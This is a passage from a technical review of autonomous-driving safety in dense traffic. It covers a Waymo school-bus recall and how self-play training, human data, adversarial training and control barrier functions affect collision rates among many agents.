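With the simplest reward, cars seemed to leave the road less often in dense traffic, mainly because more of them crashed first. With the full reward, adjusting for these earlier crashes makes the rise steeper, from 1.75-fold to about 2.3-fold.

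The reward suggests how other vehicles could cause a car to leave its lane. At each decision, the policy chooses a speed and a sideways offset from the lane centre. The risk term penalizes being too close to the most threatening vehicle or obstacle, and it has four times the weight of the terms for lane-keeping and speed. If a vehicle comes close on the left, the policy can therefore improve its reward by moving right. The risk term does not penalize being close to the edge of the road. As traffic grows denser, the car has to move aside more often, and a small steering error near the edge can take it off the road.

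The version with the risk term probably doesn't leave the road on purpose, since the penalty for doing so is 50 points, while the penalty for a collision is between 25 and 50 depending on the car's speed. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the rise in road departures as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. The version without the risk term almost never left the road but crashed far more often, so in this case more violations came with fewer collisions.

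However, a car can leave the road even without crowded traffic. Sisask and colleagues inspected 56 failures in short scenes based on Waymo recordings. Of these, 18% came from driving too close to the road edge, and another 14% came from turning away from the edge so sharply that the rear of the car hit it.

### Waymo and the school buses

A violation on public roads shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, where drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October. By 24 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases, according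 to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software update released on 20 August and widely installed in mid-September. The system already had a feature to keep vehicles from blocking buses, and the update changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the system sometimes classified a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the vehicle drove on. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

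Fleet growth alone is a poor explanation for such a sudden problem. Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so the 12 citations came over roughly 14 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 85 citations over the 100 million miles it had completed by July 2025, but it dates the first known event with this cause to 22 September.

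Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed, though, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. The update also arrived around the start of a new school year. At least some Austin buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, and a district without them would probably report fewer violations.

According to Waymo's report, the fault arose from an interaction between one vehicle and one bus, in which the system had to choose between staying stopped and getting out of the way. Busy streets might make that choice harder, but the report does not cite traffic density as a cause either, and none of the published figures break incidents down by traffic level.

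The fix did not end the violations. The Austin district reported five more in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), although the rollout continued until the 17th. An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes how the vehicle stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the vehicle drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

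In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But the period after the fix was also much longer. If the incidents began in mid-September 2025 and the count continued until the new inquiry opened, there were about nine school weeks before the fix and perhaps 38 after it. Even if the weekly rate had fallen by three-quarters, slightly more than half of the incidents would have come after the fix. A growing fleet would increase that share further.

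Waymo later said that it had received no citations since March, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator's total counts are confidential. Citations are also an incomplete measure, because the first event in Waymo's chronology did not lead to one.

The most useful missing figure is the number of stopped school buses that the vehicles encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Dividing violations by encounters would remove the effect of fleet size. Comparing these rates between quiet and busy streets under the same software version would test whether difficult scenes made violations more likely.

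## Does more training remove the loss of safety?

More training removes most of a policy's collisions with drivers like those it trained with, even in busy scenes. The same policy can still collide several times as often among drivers who behave differently, and longer training alone has not reliably removed that difference. The variety of the training scenes seems to matter more than the length of training.

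### From one vehicle in five to fewer than one in a hundred

In 2022, the best policy that Vinitsky and colleagues trained in Nocturne drove 20.3% of its vehicles into another vehicle or a road edge. In 2025, Cornelisse and colleagues trained a self-play policy on recordings from the same Waymo dataset and tested it on 10,000 unseen scenes. On average, 0.44% of the vehicles in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road, a combined rate about 27 times lower than the 2022 policy's. The small network, with about 50,000 parameters, trained in a day on one GPU, and its collision rate was still falling slowly when training stopped.

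Several differences between the tests make that ratio a poor measure of progress. Nocturne hid anything that another vehicle blocked from view, while the 2025 simulator did not model blocked views. The 2025 average also includes vehicles that barely had to move. Leaving them out raises the two rates to about 0.5% and 0.6% and cuts the ratio to about 18. Nocturne's figure is a share of all vehicles, whereas the 2025 figures are averages over scenes. The policies controlled up to 20 vehicles per scene in Nocturne and up to 64 in 2025. Neither test had traffic lights, and the 2025 test had no pedestrians or cyclists.

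In the 2025 experiment, Cornelisse and colleagues trained on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 scenes. With 10,000 or more, they found no significant difference between performance on training scenes and on unseen ones, so the low collision rate did not come from memorizing the training scenes.

The policy still struggled with tasks that were rare in the data. The researchers altered 13 scenes so that the goals of 27 vehicles lay behind them. The share of vehicles reaching their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%, and the collision rate rose from zero to 10%. Another 15 minutes of training on those 13 scenes brought the success rate back to 100%. The network could therefore learn to turn around, but the researchers trained and tested it on the same scenes, so the result doesn't show whether it could do so in others.

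### A trillion steps of self-play

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest case for more training. It describes one policy trained over 1.6 billion km in Gigaflow, a simulator and training system. Training took about a trillion steps, some 500 times as many as Cornelisse and colleagues used. The run took under ten days on eight graphics processors and cost under $8,000 at the quoted price of less than $5 per million km.

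Gigaflow ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 agents. Its eight maps each had 4 to 40 km of lanes, and the system randomly stretched, sheared and flipped them. With 150 agents, the smallest map would have one for every 27 metres of lane, so training included traffic jams and gridlock. Waymo scenes, by contrast, last only nine seconds and often involve little interaction.

A single network controlled every car, lorry, bicycle and pedestrian. Each agent was rewarded for reaching its goal and for driving near the centre of its lane, and penalized for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh manoeuvres. The system set the weights of these terms at random for each agent. An agent knew its own weights but not those of the others or where they were heading. Some of the drivers it met were likely to run a red light, and a few would drive against the traffic, but it could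 not identify them in advance.

Most driving is uneventful, so the training algorithm discarded up to 80% of the experience and kept the moments that turned out better or worse than the system had predicted.

The cars learned to handle crowded places late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars drove out of their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion, they could merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. The cars needed a trillion steps to master a harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights. A policy that has trained for only a few billion steps may therefore look fully trained in ordinary scenes but still lack skills that matter in dense traffic.

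The trained policy beat the best earlier results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo scenes, without training on any of these benchmarks. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one and blamed none on the policy. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. In Waymax the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged five of them to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They did not break down either collision count by traffic density.

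In Gigaflow's long test, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. That is more than three times the average distance between police-reported human crashes in the United States. But copies of the policy drove all the other vehicles, with reward settings that put safety first, so the surrounding traffic was more considerate than the traffic human drivers face. The researchers also reduced the random disturbances used in training and let the policy make decisions more often.

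The Waymax results give a sense of how much the surrounding traffic matters. At eight seconds each, 44,097 runs add up to about 98 hours of driving, so five avoidable collisions amount to one every 20 hours. The 17.5-year interval is nearly 8,000 times as long. Much of that difference could come from the choice of scenes, since Waymo's short recordings include many merges and unprotected turns, while long journeys have quiet stretches. Still, the 17.5-year figure comes from traffic made up of careful copies of the policy, so it can't be applied to mixed traffic.

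### More scenes, the same amount of driving

Policies trained on more scenes are usually also trained for longer. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two effects in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained each policy for 20 billion steps of self-play on between 10 and 50,000 Waymo scenes, which they call maps. A policy trained on 10 maps therefore saw each one 5,000 times as often as a policy trained on 50,000.

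The researchers then tested the policies ten times on each of the 200 unseen scenes in which the ego vehicle's path crossed other paths most often. The table shows results for policies trained without human data.

| Training maps | At-fault collisions, IDM traffic | At-fault collisions, replayed humans | All collisions, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.2% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 29.9% | 34.6% |
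| 1,000 | 5.8% | 7.6% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 4.1% | 9.0% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 7.6% |

Increasing the number of training maps from 10 to 10,000 cut at-fault collisions among IDM cars by more than 90%. The small rise at 50,000 maps is probably noise. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because ten runs of the same scene tend to have similar results. Total collisions still fell at 50,000 maps, so the extra maps may still have helped.

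The share of collisions in which the policy was at fault also fell, from about nine in ten with 10 maps to half with 50,000. But the ego vehicle was counted as at fault only when it hit something in front of it, so some of the other collisions may be side impacts that a careful driver would have avoided.

Training on more maps made interactive scenes much safer, but they remained more dangerous than ordinary ones. For policies that also learned from half an hour of human driving, raising the number of maps from 10 to 50,000 cut at-fault collisions with replayed humans from 14% to 0.7% in ordinary scenes and from 34.6% to 2.6% in the 200 interactive scenes. The gap shrank from about 21 percentage points to 2, which is a large gain for a passenger, but the interactive rate went from 2.5 to 3.7 times the ordinary rate. The last ratio is rough because the 0.7% could easily be 0.4% or 1%, but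 there is no sign that the relative difference was disappearing. Part of that difference arises because interactive scenes give a policy more chances to collide.

### The gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues tested much longer training, running self-play for 100 billion steps and measuring the policy's at-fault collisions along the way. With a simple reward, the policy almost never collided at any point they tested when the other cars ran the same policy. Among IDM cars, its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily with training. The gap was even wider with a more detailed reward that included terms for comfort and lane-keeping.

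The next table gives the final at-fault collision rates for the simple reward on BehaviorBench's random and interactive test sets. SMART is the model trained to imitate human traffic.

| Who drives the other cars | Random scenes | Interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same policy | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| IDM | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| SMART | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Aggressive self-play policy | 0.9% | 3.6% |
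| Cautious self-play policy | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Log replay | 9.5% | 21.2% |

Interactive scenes added two collisions per 1,000 runs when the policy drove among copies of itself, a difference that could be chance, and 26 when it drove among IDM cars. Training had therefore removed nearly all of the extra danger in familiar traffic but left much of it in unfamiliar traffic, which a developer who tested the policy only against itself would have missed.

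The log-replay figures exaggerate the danger because replayed cars can't react. The results in cautious traffic are more informative because the policy hit cautious cars, which leave large gaps and yield readily, more often than it hit aggressive ones. Aggressive driving therefore doesn't fully explain the policy's failures, since a car that stops when the policy expects it to go is also a hazard.

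A later result is less discouraging about longer training. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) took a self-play policy that had trained for 100 billion steps and trained it for another billion. Its average at-fault collision rate across eight kinds of traffic in the interactive scenes fell from 3.75% to 2.17%. In 8,000 runs, that is about 300 collisions before the extra training and 174 after, a difference far too large to be explained by chance in the test runs.

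The policy is unlikely to have learned so much from 1% more experience. The additional training used a small learning rate on a schedule that normally shrinks it towards zero, which may have stabilized a policy that was still fluctuating. The policy's own network also controlled the traffic in four of the eight kinds tested, so the average is a poor measure of how much the policy improved around vehicles that its network didn't control.

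None of these experiments added vehicles to a fixed scene and compared policies at different stages of training. They show how training affects safety in more interactive scenes, which usually also contain more vehicles, but not how it changes the exponent $b$.

### Why copies come to rely on one another

Self-play trains a policy to drive among copies of itself, but in deployment it meets drivers who behave differently. Let $J(\pi, \mu)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns among drivers who follow policy $\mu$. Self-play raises $J(\pi, \pi)$, but a test in unfamiliar traffic measures $J(\pi, \mu)$ for some other $\mu$, and raising $J(\pi, \pi)$ does not guarantee that $J(\pi, \mu)$ will rise too.

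Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap at the same moment. Either car can safely go first, the one on the left or the one on the right, as long as both drivers follow the same rule. Self-play may settle on either rule. If a policy that learned "left goes first" meets a driver who learned "right goes first", both go when the policy is on the left and both wait when it is on the right, so half of these encounters become conflicts and half become standoffs. A billion more encounters between copies of the policy would not reveal the problem, because the copies all follow the same rule.

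The same thing can happen with merging. If copies of a policy brake whenever another car starts to enter their lane, the policy learns that it can safely cut in. An IDM car brakes only once the other car is ahead of it in its lane, so cutting in can cause a collision.

Rewards for reaching a goal quickly also encourage policies to take risks. In the 2026 experiments of Cornelisse and colleagues, the reward loses 1% of its value with each step of a tenth of a second. Policies trained without human data finished their runs in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for those trained with it. At the start of a run, a goal 38 steps away is worth 0.68 points and one 64 steps away is worth 0.53. If a collision carries a penalty of 1 point and ends the run halfway through, hurrying raises the expected reward unless it adds roughly a 10% chance of crashing. That added chance can be close to zero when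 the other cars are driven by copies of the same policy that make way.

Policies trained without self-play can also depend on familiar partners. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies against replayed human traffic. These policies had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2–0.3% in that traffic but 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. Training with any single kind of partner seems to leave gaps in what a policy learns.

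### Varied rewards

One remedy is to make the copies less alike. Distelzweig and colleagues followed Gigaflow's example and trained a second policy with ten settings drawn at random for each agent, including its speed limit and collision penalty. After 100 billion training steps, they tested this policy, set to its normal driving style, in interactive scenes with IDM traffic. It had 37 at-fault collisions in 1,000 runs (3.7%), which is not really different from the 40 (4.0%) for the policy trained with a fixed, simple reward.

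The varied policy did better than the fixed-reward policy in other traffic. Wei and colleagues' starting policy, trained the same way as the varied policy, had an average at-fault rate of 3.75% over eight kinds of traffic, compared with 6.1% for the fixed-reward policy. Varied rewards probably explain some of the improvement, but the varied policy's own network drove the vehicles in half of the eight kinds of traffic, so part of the test used familiar traffic.

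Gigaflow's success must therefore have depended on more than random reward weights. It trained for ten times as many steps, varied the size and handling of vehicles, distorted its maps, and added noise to what agents observed and how they moved. Cornelisse and colleagues note that it also used "blind" agents, which teach other agents not to assume they have been seen. No published experiment has removed these features one at a time at that scale, so it is unclear which of them made the policy robust.

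The Tartu experiments by Sisask and colleagues suggest that Gigaflow's results are hard to reproduce. The team tried two networks, a transformer and a simpler Deep Sets network similar to Gigaflow's. On CARLA's Longest6 routes, their Deep Sets policy had almost five times as many vehicle collisions per kilometre as Gigaflow's policy. Their transformer policy had a collision rate close to Gigaflow's but left the road more than three times as often.

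Part of that gap may reflect familiarity with Tartu, where the other two policies learned to drive, while Gigaflow trained on variants of synthetic CARLA maps. The Tartu experiments show that smaller-scale self-play can produce low collision rates without matching Gigaflow's other results, but they do not show that a full-scale repetition would fail to match them.

### Half an hour of human driving

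Human recordings can steer self-play towards conventions that people use. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a policy by imitation on a small amount of human driving. They then froze it and ran self-play with an extra penalty for straying from it:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)\bigr].$$

$L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO loss, $\tau$ is the frozen imitation policy, and $\pi$ is the policy being trained. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the action probabilities of $\tau$ and $\pi$ differ in the situations that $\pi$ encounters, and $\lambda$, here 0.075, sets the strength of the penalty. The trained policy can still improve on the imitation policy, which drives badly on its own.

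With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions with replayed humans in ordinary scenes fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. The collisions also became milder. At-fault collisions that changed the ego vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph fell from about 50 per 10,000 scenes without human data to about one per 10,000 with three hours of it.

However, the overall success rate barely changed. The policy reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in 96.7% of scenes without human data and 96.8% with 30 minutes of it. Fewer vehicles collided, but the share that left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. This is probably still a good trade-off for people outside the car.

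The benefit was also less consistent in traffic that did not come from human recordings. These are the at-fault collision rates in the 200 interactive scenes for policies trained on 50,000 maps:

| Human data | Replayed humans | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Every amount of human data tested cut collisions with replayed humans by at least a third, but three hours of data made almost no difference among IDM cars. The policies seem to have learned human habits more than a general ability to handle unfamiliar drivers. Human habits are more useful for a car that will drive among people, though replayed humans are imperfect substitutes for real ones because they cannot react.

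The training method can matter as much as the data. In an experiment at an intersection in Frankfurt, published in March 2026, policies that replanned every half-second had a collision rate of 14.04% after open-loop training and 5.81% after closed-loop training. Closed-loop training addresses covariate shift directly because the policy learns to deal with the results of its own actions. But a collision rate of nearly 6% is still high, and results from one intersection can't show how well the benefit carries over to others.

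### Hostile traffic and second attempts

Adversarial training uses attackers instead of cooperative copies. *World Models as Adversaries* takes a model that predicts ordinary traffic and trains it to control one or two attackers in each scene, chosen for how much trouble they could cause. To measure each attacker's contribution to an attack, it replays the scene with that attacker driving normally. It then stops training the attackers and trains the planner against them, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour in normal traffic.

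On the nuPlan scenes in Test14-hard, the planner's collision score rose from 89.15 to 93.38 in ordinary learned traffic and from 88.24 to 91.54 with attackers present. Higher scores are better, but nuPlan gives partial credit for some collisions, so the score isn't the share of runs without a collision. The planner's progress score fell from 87.93 to 83.60 in ordinary traffic and from 82.83 to 79.07 with attackers present, so some of the improvement in the collision score may come from driving less far.

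Adding attackers also hurt the retrained planner less than the original by most measures. Its overall score fell by 3.14 points, compared with 4.15 for the original, and its time-to-collision measure fell by 2.57 points, compared with 6.25. However, its collision measure fell by more, 1.84 points compared with 0.91. The retrained planner still had the better collision measure both with and without attackers, but its lead was slightly smaller with them.

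CounterPlay, a method from Wei and colleagues, lets a policy retry tasks it has failed. The simulator saves its state at regular intervals. When a car crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time, the system returns to a saved state and tries again with five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the car completes the task without causing another vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so sooner than in the failed attempt. After checking the retry again with new random choices, the system trains the policy to make the same moves in its normal style.

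This changed progress more than safety. The starting policy ran out of time in 23.1% of interactive runs, and CounterPlay turned 45.9% of those failures into clean successes. Ordinary self-play with the same additional budget fixed only 4.9%. The average score rose from 58.5 to 66.6, while ordinary self-play left it at 58.7. Collisions depended on the style in which the policy then drove:

| At-fault collisions | Normal style | Halfway to aggressive | Aggressive style |
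|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 3.75% | 4.03% | 4.38% |
| More ordinary self-play | 2.17% | 2.75% | 3.12% |
| CounterPlay | 2.57% | 1.79% | 1.92% |

In the normal style, ordinary self-play had slightly fewer collisions than CounterPlay, although its score had barely changed. In the more assertive styles, CounterPlay was clearly safer, perhaps because it had learned when pushing ahead would work.

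A simpler method achieved a lower at-fault collision rate in the normal style than either of these. Wei and colleagues trained the policy to imitate its own cautious style, without searching through past failures, and the rate fell to 1.86%. The policy's score rose to 61.2, still well below CounterPlay's. The policy could already drive more carefully, and additional training mainly had to make it do so by default.

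## Can a policy trained among a few agents stay safe among many?

In simulation, a policy trained among a few agents can stay safe among many if the area grows with the number of agents and they all run the same policy. Controllers trained with 8 or 16 agents have worked among more than 1,000 with few collisions. When researchers packed that many agents into a small area, up to a fifth of them collided. Control barrier functions, a tool from control theory, can explain why safety need not depend on the number of agents, but they rely on conditions that public roads don't meet.

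### Handling a changing number of neighbours

A standard neural network takes an input of fixed length, but the number of road users near a car keeps changing. To handle this, a small network called a shared encoder turns each neighbour's position and velocity into a list of features, using the same calculation for every neighbour. Another operation then combines these lists into one list of fixed length, whatever the number or order of the neighbours.

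Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, combined the lists by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature:

$$\rho(o_i) = \text{RowMax}(\sigma(W o_i)).$$

Each column of $o_i$ describes one neighbour of agent $i$, $W$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one feature measures how close a neighbour is and another how fast it is approaching. Neighbours with features (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) pool to (0.9, 0.8), and adding a third neighbour at (0.3, 0.3) changes nothing. Dropping unimportant neighbours is useful in a crowd, but the pooled list doesn't record how many neighbours there were. In this example it also merges a close car that is hardly approaching with a distant one approaching fast, so the two look like a single car that is both close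 and approaching fast. Real networks use many more features, which makes such mix-ups less likely.

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) instead used attention, which takes a weighted average over neighbours. A small network scores each neighbour, and a softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A dangerous neighbour can therefore get less weight in a crowd. If it scores 3 points higher than all the others, it gets 74% of the weight among 8 neighbours but only 24% among 64. Training among a few neighbours may never produce a larger gap in scores.

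Both methods let a network accept 60 neighbours after training with 6. Neither ensures that it will respond to them sensibly.

### What a cap leaves out

Driving simulators often cap the list of neighbours as well. The cap was 16 in Nocturne, 31 in BehaviorBench and 63 in the Tartu study. If a policy receives only its nearest neighbours, its field of view shrinks as traffic gets denser. A full training square in Tartu, with 32 agents and 48 stationary vehicles, held 20 objects per hectare. If the objects are spread evenly, the last one on the list is about this far away:

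| Cap | 20 objects per hectare | 80 objects per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 m | 25 m |
| 31 | 70 m | 35 m |
| 63 | 100 m | 50 m |

At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a one-second delay needs about 33 metres to stop. In the denser scene, a policy with a cap of 16 would get no information about a stopped car until it was too late to stop.

Parked cars make this worse because they take up places on the list. A car 60 metres away and approaching at 15 m/s will arrive in four seconds, but 16 parked cars closer to the ego vehicle would push it off a list of 16. Choosing neighbours by time to collision instead of distance would avoid this mistake.

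A cap does no harm if it exceeds the number of neighbours that can physically fit within sensing range. The proof behind GCBF+ uses a cap of this kind. Its simulated robots are 0.1 units wide and sense others within 0.5 units, so no more than about 110 can be in range without overlapping. Several hundred cars could fit within 50 metres of an ego vehicle, so caps of 16 to 63 don't guarantee that every neighbour is included.

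### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function assigns each situation a number $h$ that indicates how much safety margin is left. It must meet three conditions:

1. In every starting situation, $h \ge 0$.
2. In every dangerous situation, $h < 0$.
3. Whenever $h \ge 0$, the controller's action satisfies $\dot{h} + \alpha(h) \ge 0$, where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$.

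The last condition lets $h$ fall quickly while the margin is large, but stops it from falling once it reaches zero. So $h$ never becomes negative, and the system never enters a dangerous situation.

Take a car approaching a stationary queue. Its speed is $v$, the gap is $g$, and its hardest possible braking is $a$. Stopping takes $v^2/2a$ metres, so the spare distance is

$$h = g - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

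If the car accelerates at $u$, then $h$ changes at the rate $-v(1 + u/a)$. With $\alpha(h) = \lambda h$, the third condition becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\lambda h}{v} - 1\right).$$

For a car at 10 m/s with a braking limit of 5 m/s² and $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, this gives:

| Gap to the queue | Spare distance $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 |
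| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

At 10 metres the car must brake as hard as it can, and it stops just as it reaches the queue. Full braking satisfies the condition at every point along the way, so the car always has a safe action. A real controller would add a safety distance to the gap.

A larger $\lambda$ lets the car brake later. When Zhang and colleagues varied the equivalent setting in GCBF+, values from 0.1 to 10 made little difference. Fewer agents reached their goals at 0.01, and more collided at 100.

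### The same rule for every agent

A single barrier function for a whole scene would need the state of every agent as input, which becomes unmanageable as their number grows. Qin and colleagues instead gave each agent its own function $h_i$, which depends only on the agent's state $s_i$ and its observation $o_i$ of nearby agents. The third condition then reads

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial s_i}\,\dot{s}_i + \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial o_i}\,\dot{o}_i + \alpha(h_i) \ge 0.$$

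The first term covers the agent's own motion and the second covers the motion of its neighbours.

If every agent starts with $h_i \ge 0$ and satisfies the condition, $h_i$ never becomes negative, so no agent comes too close to a neighbour and none collide. The proof does not depend on the number of agents. Under the pairwise risk model, even a tiny chance of collision per pair adds up as vehicles are added, but here the chance for each pair is exactly zero, so the total stays zero.

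Neighbours keep entering and leaving an agent's sensing range. If $h_i$ jumped whenever a new neighbour appeared, it could become negative before the agent had time to react. GCBF+ therefore requires that a neighbour has no effect on $h$ at the edge of the range and that its influence grows smoothly as it approaches. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under this requirement, one barrier function can cover any number of agents. In their tests, the attention weights faded to zero near the edge, although the training did not explicitly require this. Limiting each agent to a fixed number of nearest neighbours can break the requirement, because a neighbour may join or leave the list at a distance where it still affects $h$.

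### From 8 agents to 1,024

Qin and colleagues trained the barrier function and the policy together, with a penalty for violating any of the three conditions. They trained with 8 agents and then copied the networks into as many as 1,024. During the tests, a program checked each action and adjusted it if it broke the third condition. These are the results for simulated drones in a maze:

| Drones | Safe time | Safe time without adjustments | Steps that needed adjusting |
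|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 9.6% |
| 32 | 99.87% | 98.69% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 99.56% | 97.41% | 16.6% |

These figures make the drones look safer than they were because they measure the share of *time* that drones spent at a safe distance. If each incident brought a drone too close to another for 1% of a run, an unsafe share of 0.44% would mean 44 incidents for every 100 drones. In *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023) called a similar measure in another study slightly misleading and used a stricter one, the share of agents that never collided.

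It is also unclear how crowded the maze was. Qin and colleagues enlarged the area for their ground robots to keep the density similar, but they don't say whether they did so for the drones. Unsafe time rose 3.4-fold as the number of drones increased from 32 to 1,024. If the area was fixed, we would expect a rise of about 33-fold from exposure alone, so a 3.4-fold rise would be impressive. If the density was constant, we would expect no rise from exposure unless the drones also flew further, and the same figures would suggest that safety got somewhat worse.

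### Extra agents with and without extra room

In a 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues separated these cases. Their method, GCBF, treats agents as points in a graph and links those within sensing range. They trained the policies with 16 agents and then tested them in three kinds of larger scene.

An agent succeeds if it reaches its goal without ever colliding. Adding more agents to a fixed area crowded them together, and the success rate of the simulated cars fell. It also fell when the area grew in proportion to the number of agents, because start and goal positions were random and a larger area meant longer trips. A square with sides of 8 units held 16 agents, and one with sides of 64 units held 1,024. The average straight-line trip is about 4 units in the small square and 33 in the large one, so each agent passes roughly eight times as many others on the way.

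The remaining test held the density constant and limited trips to 4 units. The success rate stayed at 97.1% or higher for all three vehicle types.

That result is less surprising than the number of agents makes it seem, because a policy that receives information only about nearby agents gets much the same inputs in a scene of 16 as in a scene of 1,024 with the same density. Testing it in the larger scene is much like running the small test many times side by side. The larger test could reveal problems that spread over long distances, such as jams, but it doesn't show whether the policy can handle more agents nearby.

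Even so, the collision rate may have risen slightly with the number of agents. With a more realistic model of a small drone, again at fixed density and trip length, no agents collided in scenes of 16 or 32, but 0.2% collided in scenes of 64 and 0.7% in scenes of 128. Across 48 runs, 0.7% is about 43 of 6,144 drones, which is too many for chance alone to explain the difference from the smaller scenes.

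A separate test added one obstacle for every four agents. The lowest safety rate was 99.12%, but success fell to 84% with 128 agents and 32 obstacles. Most of the agents that failed avoided crashing but did not reach their goals, probably because the space was so crowded. The policies for scenes with obstacles seem to have been trained with 64 agents, so this test only doubled the number of agents.

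Zhang and colleagues tested GCBF+ under much heavier crowding. They trained it with 8 agents and tested it with up to 1,024 in areas of fixed size. They also tested it with 1,024 agents in larger areas with up to 128 obstacles.

| Test with 1,024 agents | Density relative to training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger areas, with obstacles | 0.6 to 2 times | Over 98% reached their goals without a collision |
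| Small areas, no obstacles | 8 to 32 times | Over 80% avoided collisions |

Both tests had the same number of agents, so the number can't explain the gap. The small areas also had no obstacles, which should have made them easier. At the highest density, the robots' bodies covered about an eighth of the floor, and an agent away from the edges had around 12 others within sensing range, compared with about 0.3 on average in training. The crowded tests therefore show that the policy can cope with more neighbours than it had in training, but only within limits.

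Crowding also kept agents from reaching their goals. GCBF+ uses a simple controller to move each agent toward its goal and changes that controller's actions only as much as safety requires, so it cannot resolve deadlocks. In one test with 1,024 agents, about 10% either never arrived or took more than ten times as long as the simple controller would have needed. A competing method trained by reinforcement learning got nearly all its agents to their goals, but far more of them collided. In the 2026 merging experiments by Teng and colleagues, as with GCBF+, many more cars got stuck but only a few more crashed.

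### Twice as many cars on the same roads

The studies so far involved robots in open space. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, July 2025) applied barrier functions to simulated roads. A learned policy chooses a skill for each car, and a controller carries it out while enforcing barrier conditions at every step. The researchers trained the system at one traffic level, then tested it on the same roads with about a third more or fewer vehicles.

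Ahmad and colleagues conclude that traffic density did not affect the success rate. The failure rates, which are 100% minus the success rates, leave more room for doubt:

| Scenario | Fewest vehicles | Same number as in training | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging (10, 15, 20) | 0.3% | 1% | 2% |
| Intersection (20, 30, 40) | 4.5% | 3% | 6% |
| Roundabout (20, 30, 40) | 1% | 1% | 2% |

In all three scenarios, failures were most common in the heaviest traffic. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so they neither prove nor rule out an effect of density. If all failures were collisions, exposure alone would roughly double the failure rate when the number of vehicles doubles. At the roundabout, that would raise it from 1% to 2%, which matches the measured increase. This doubling is easy to miss when the results are reported as a success rate that falls from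 99% to 98%.

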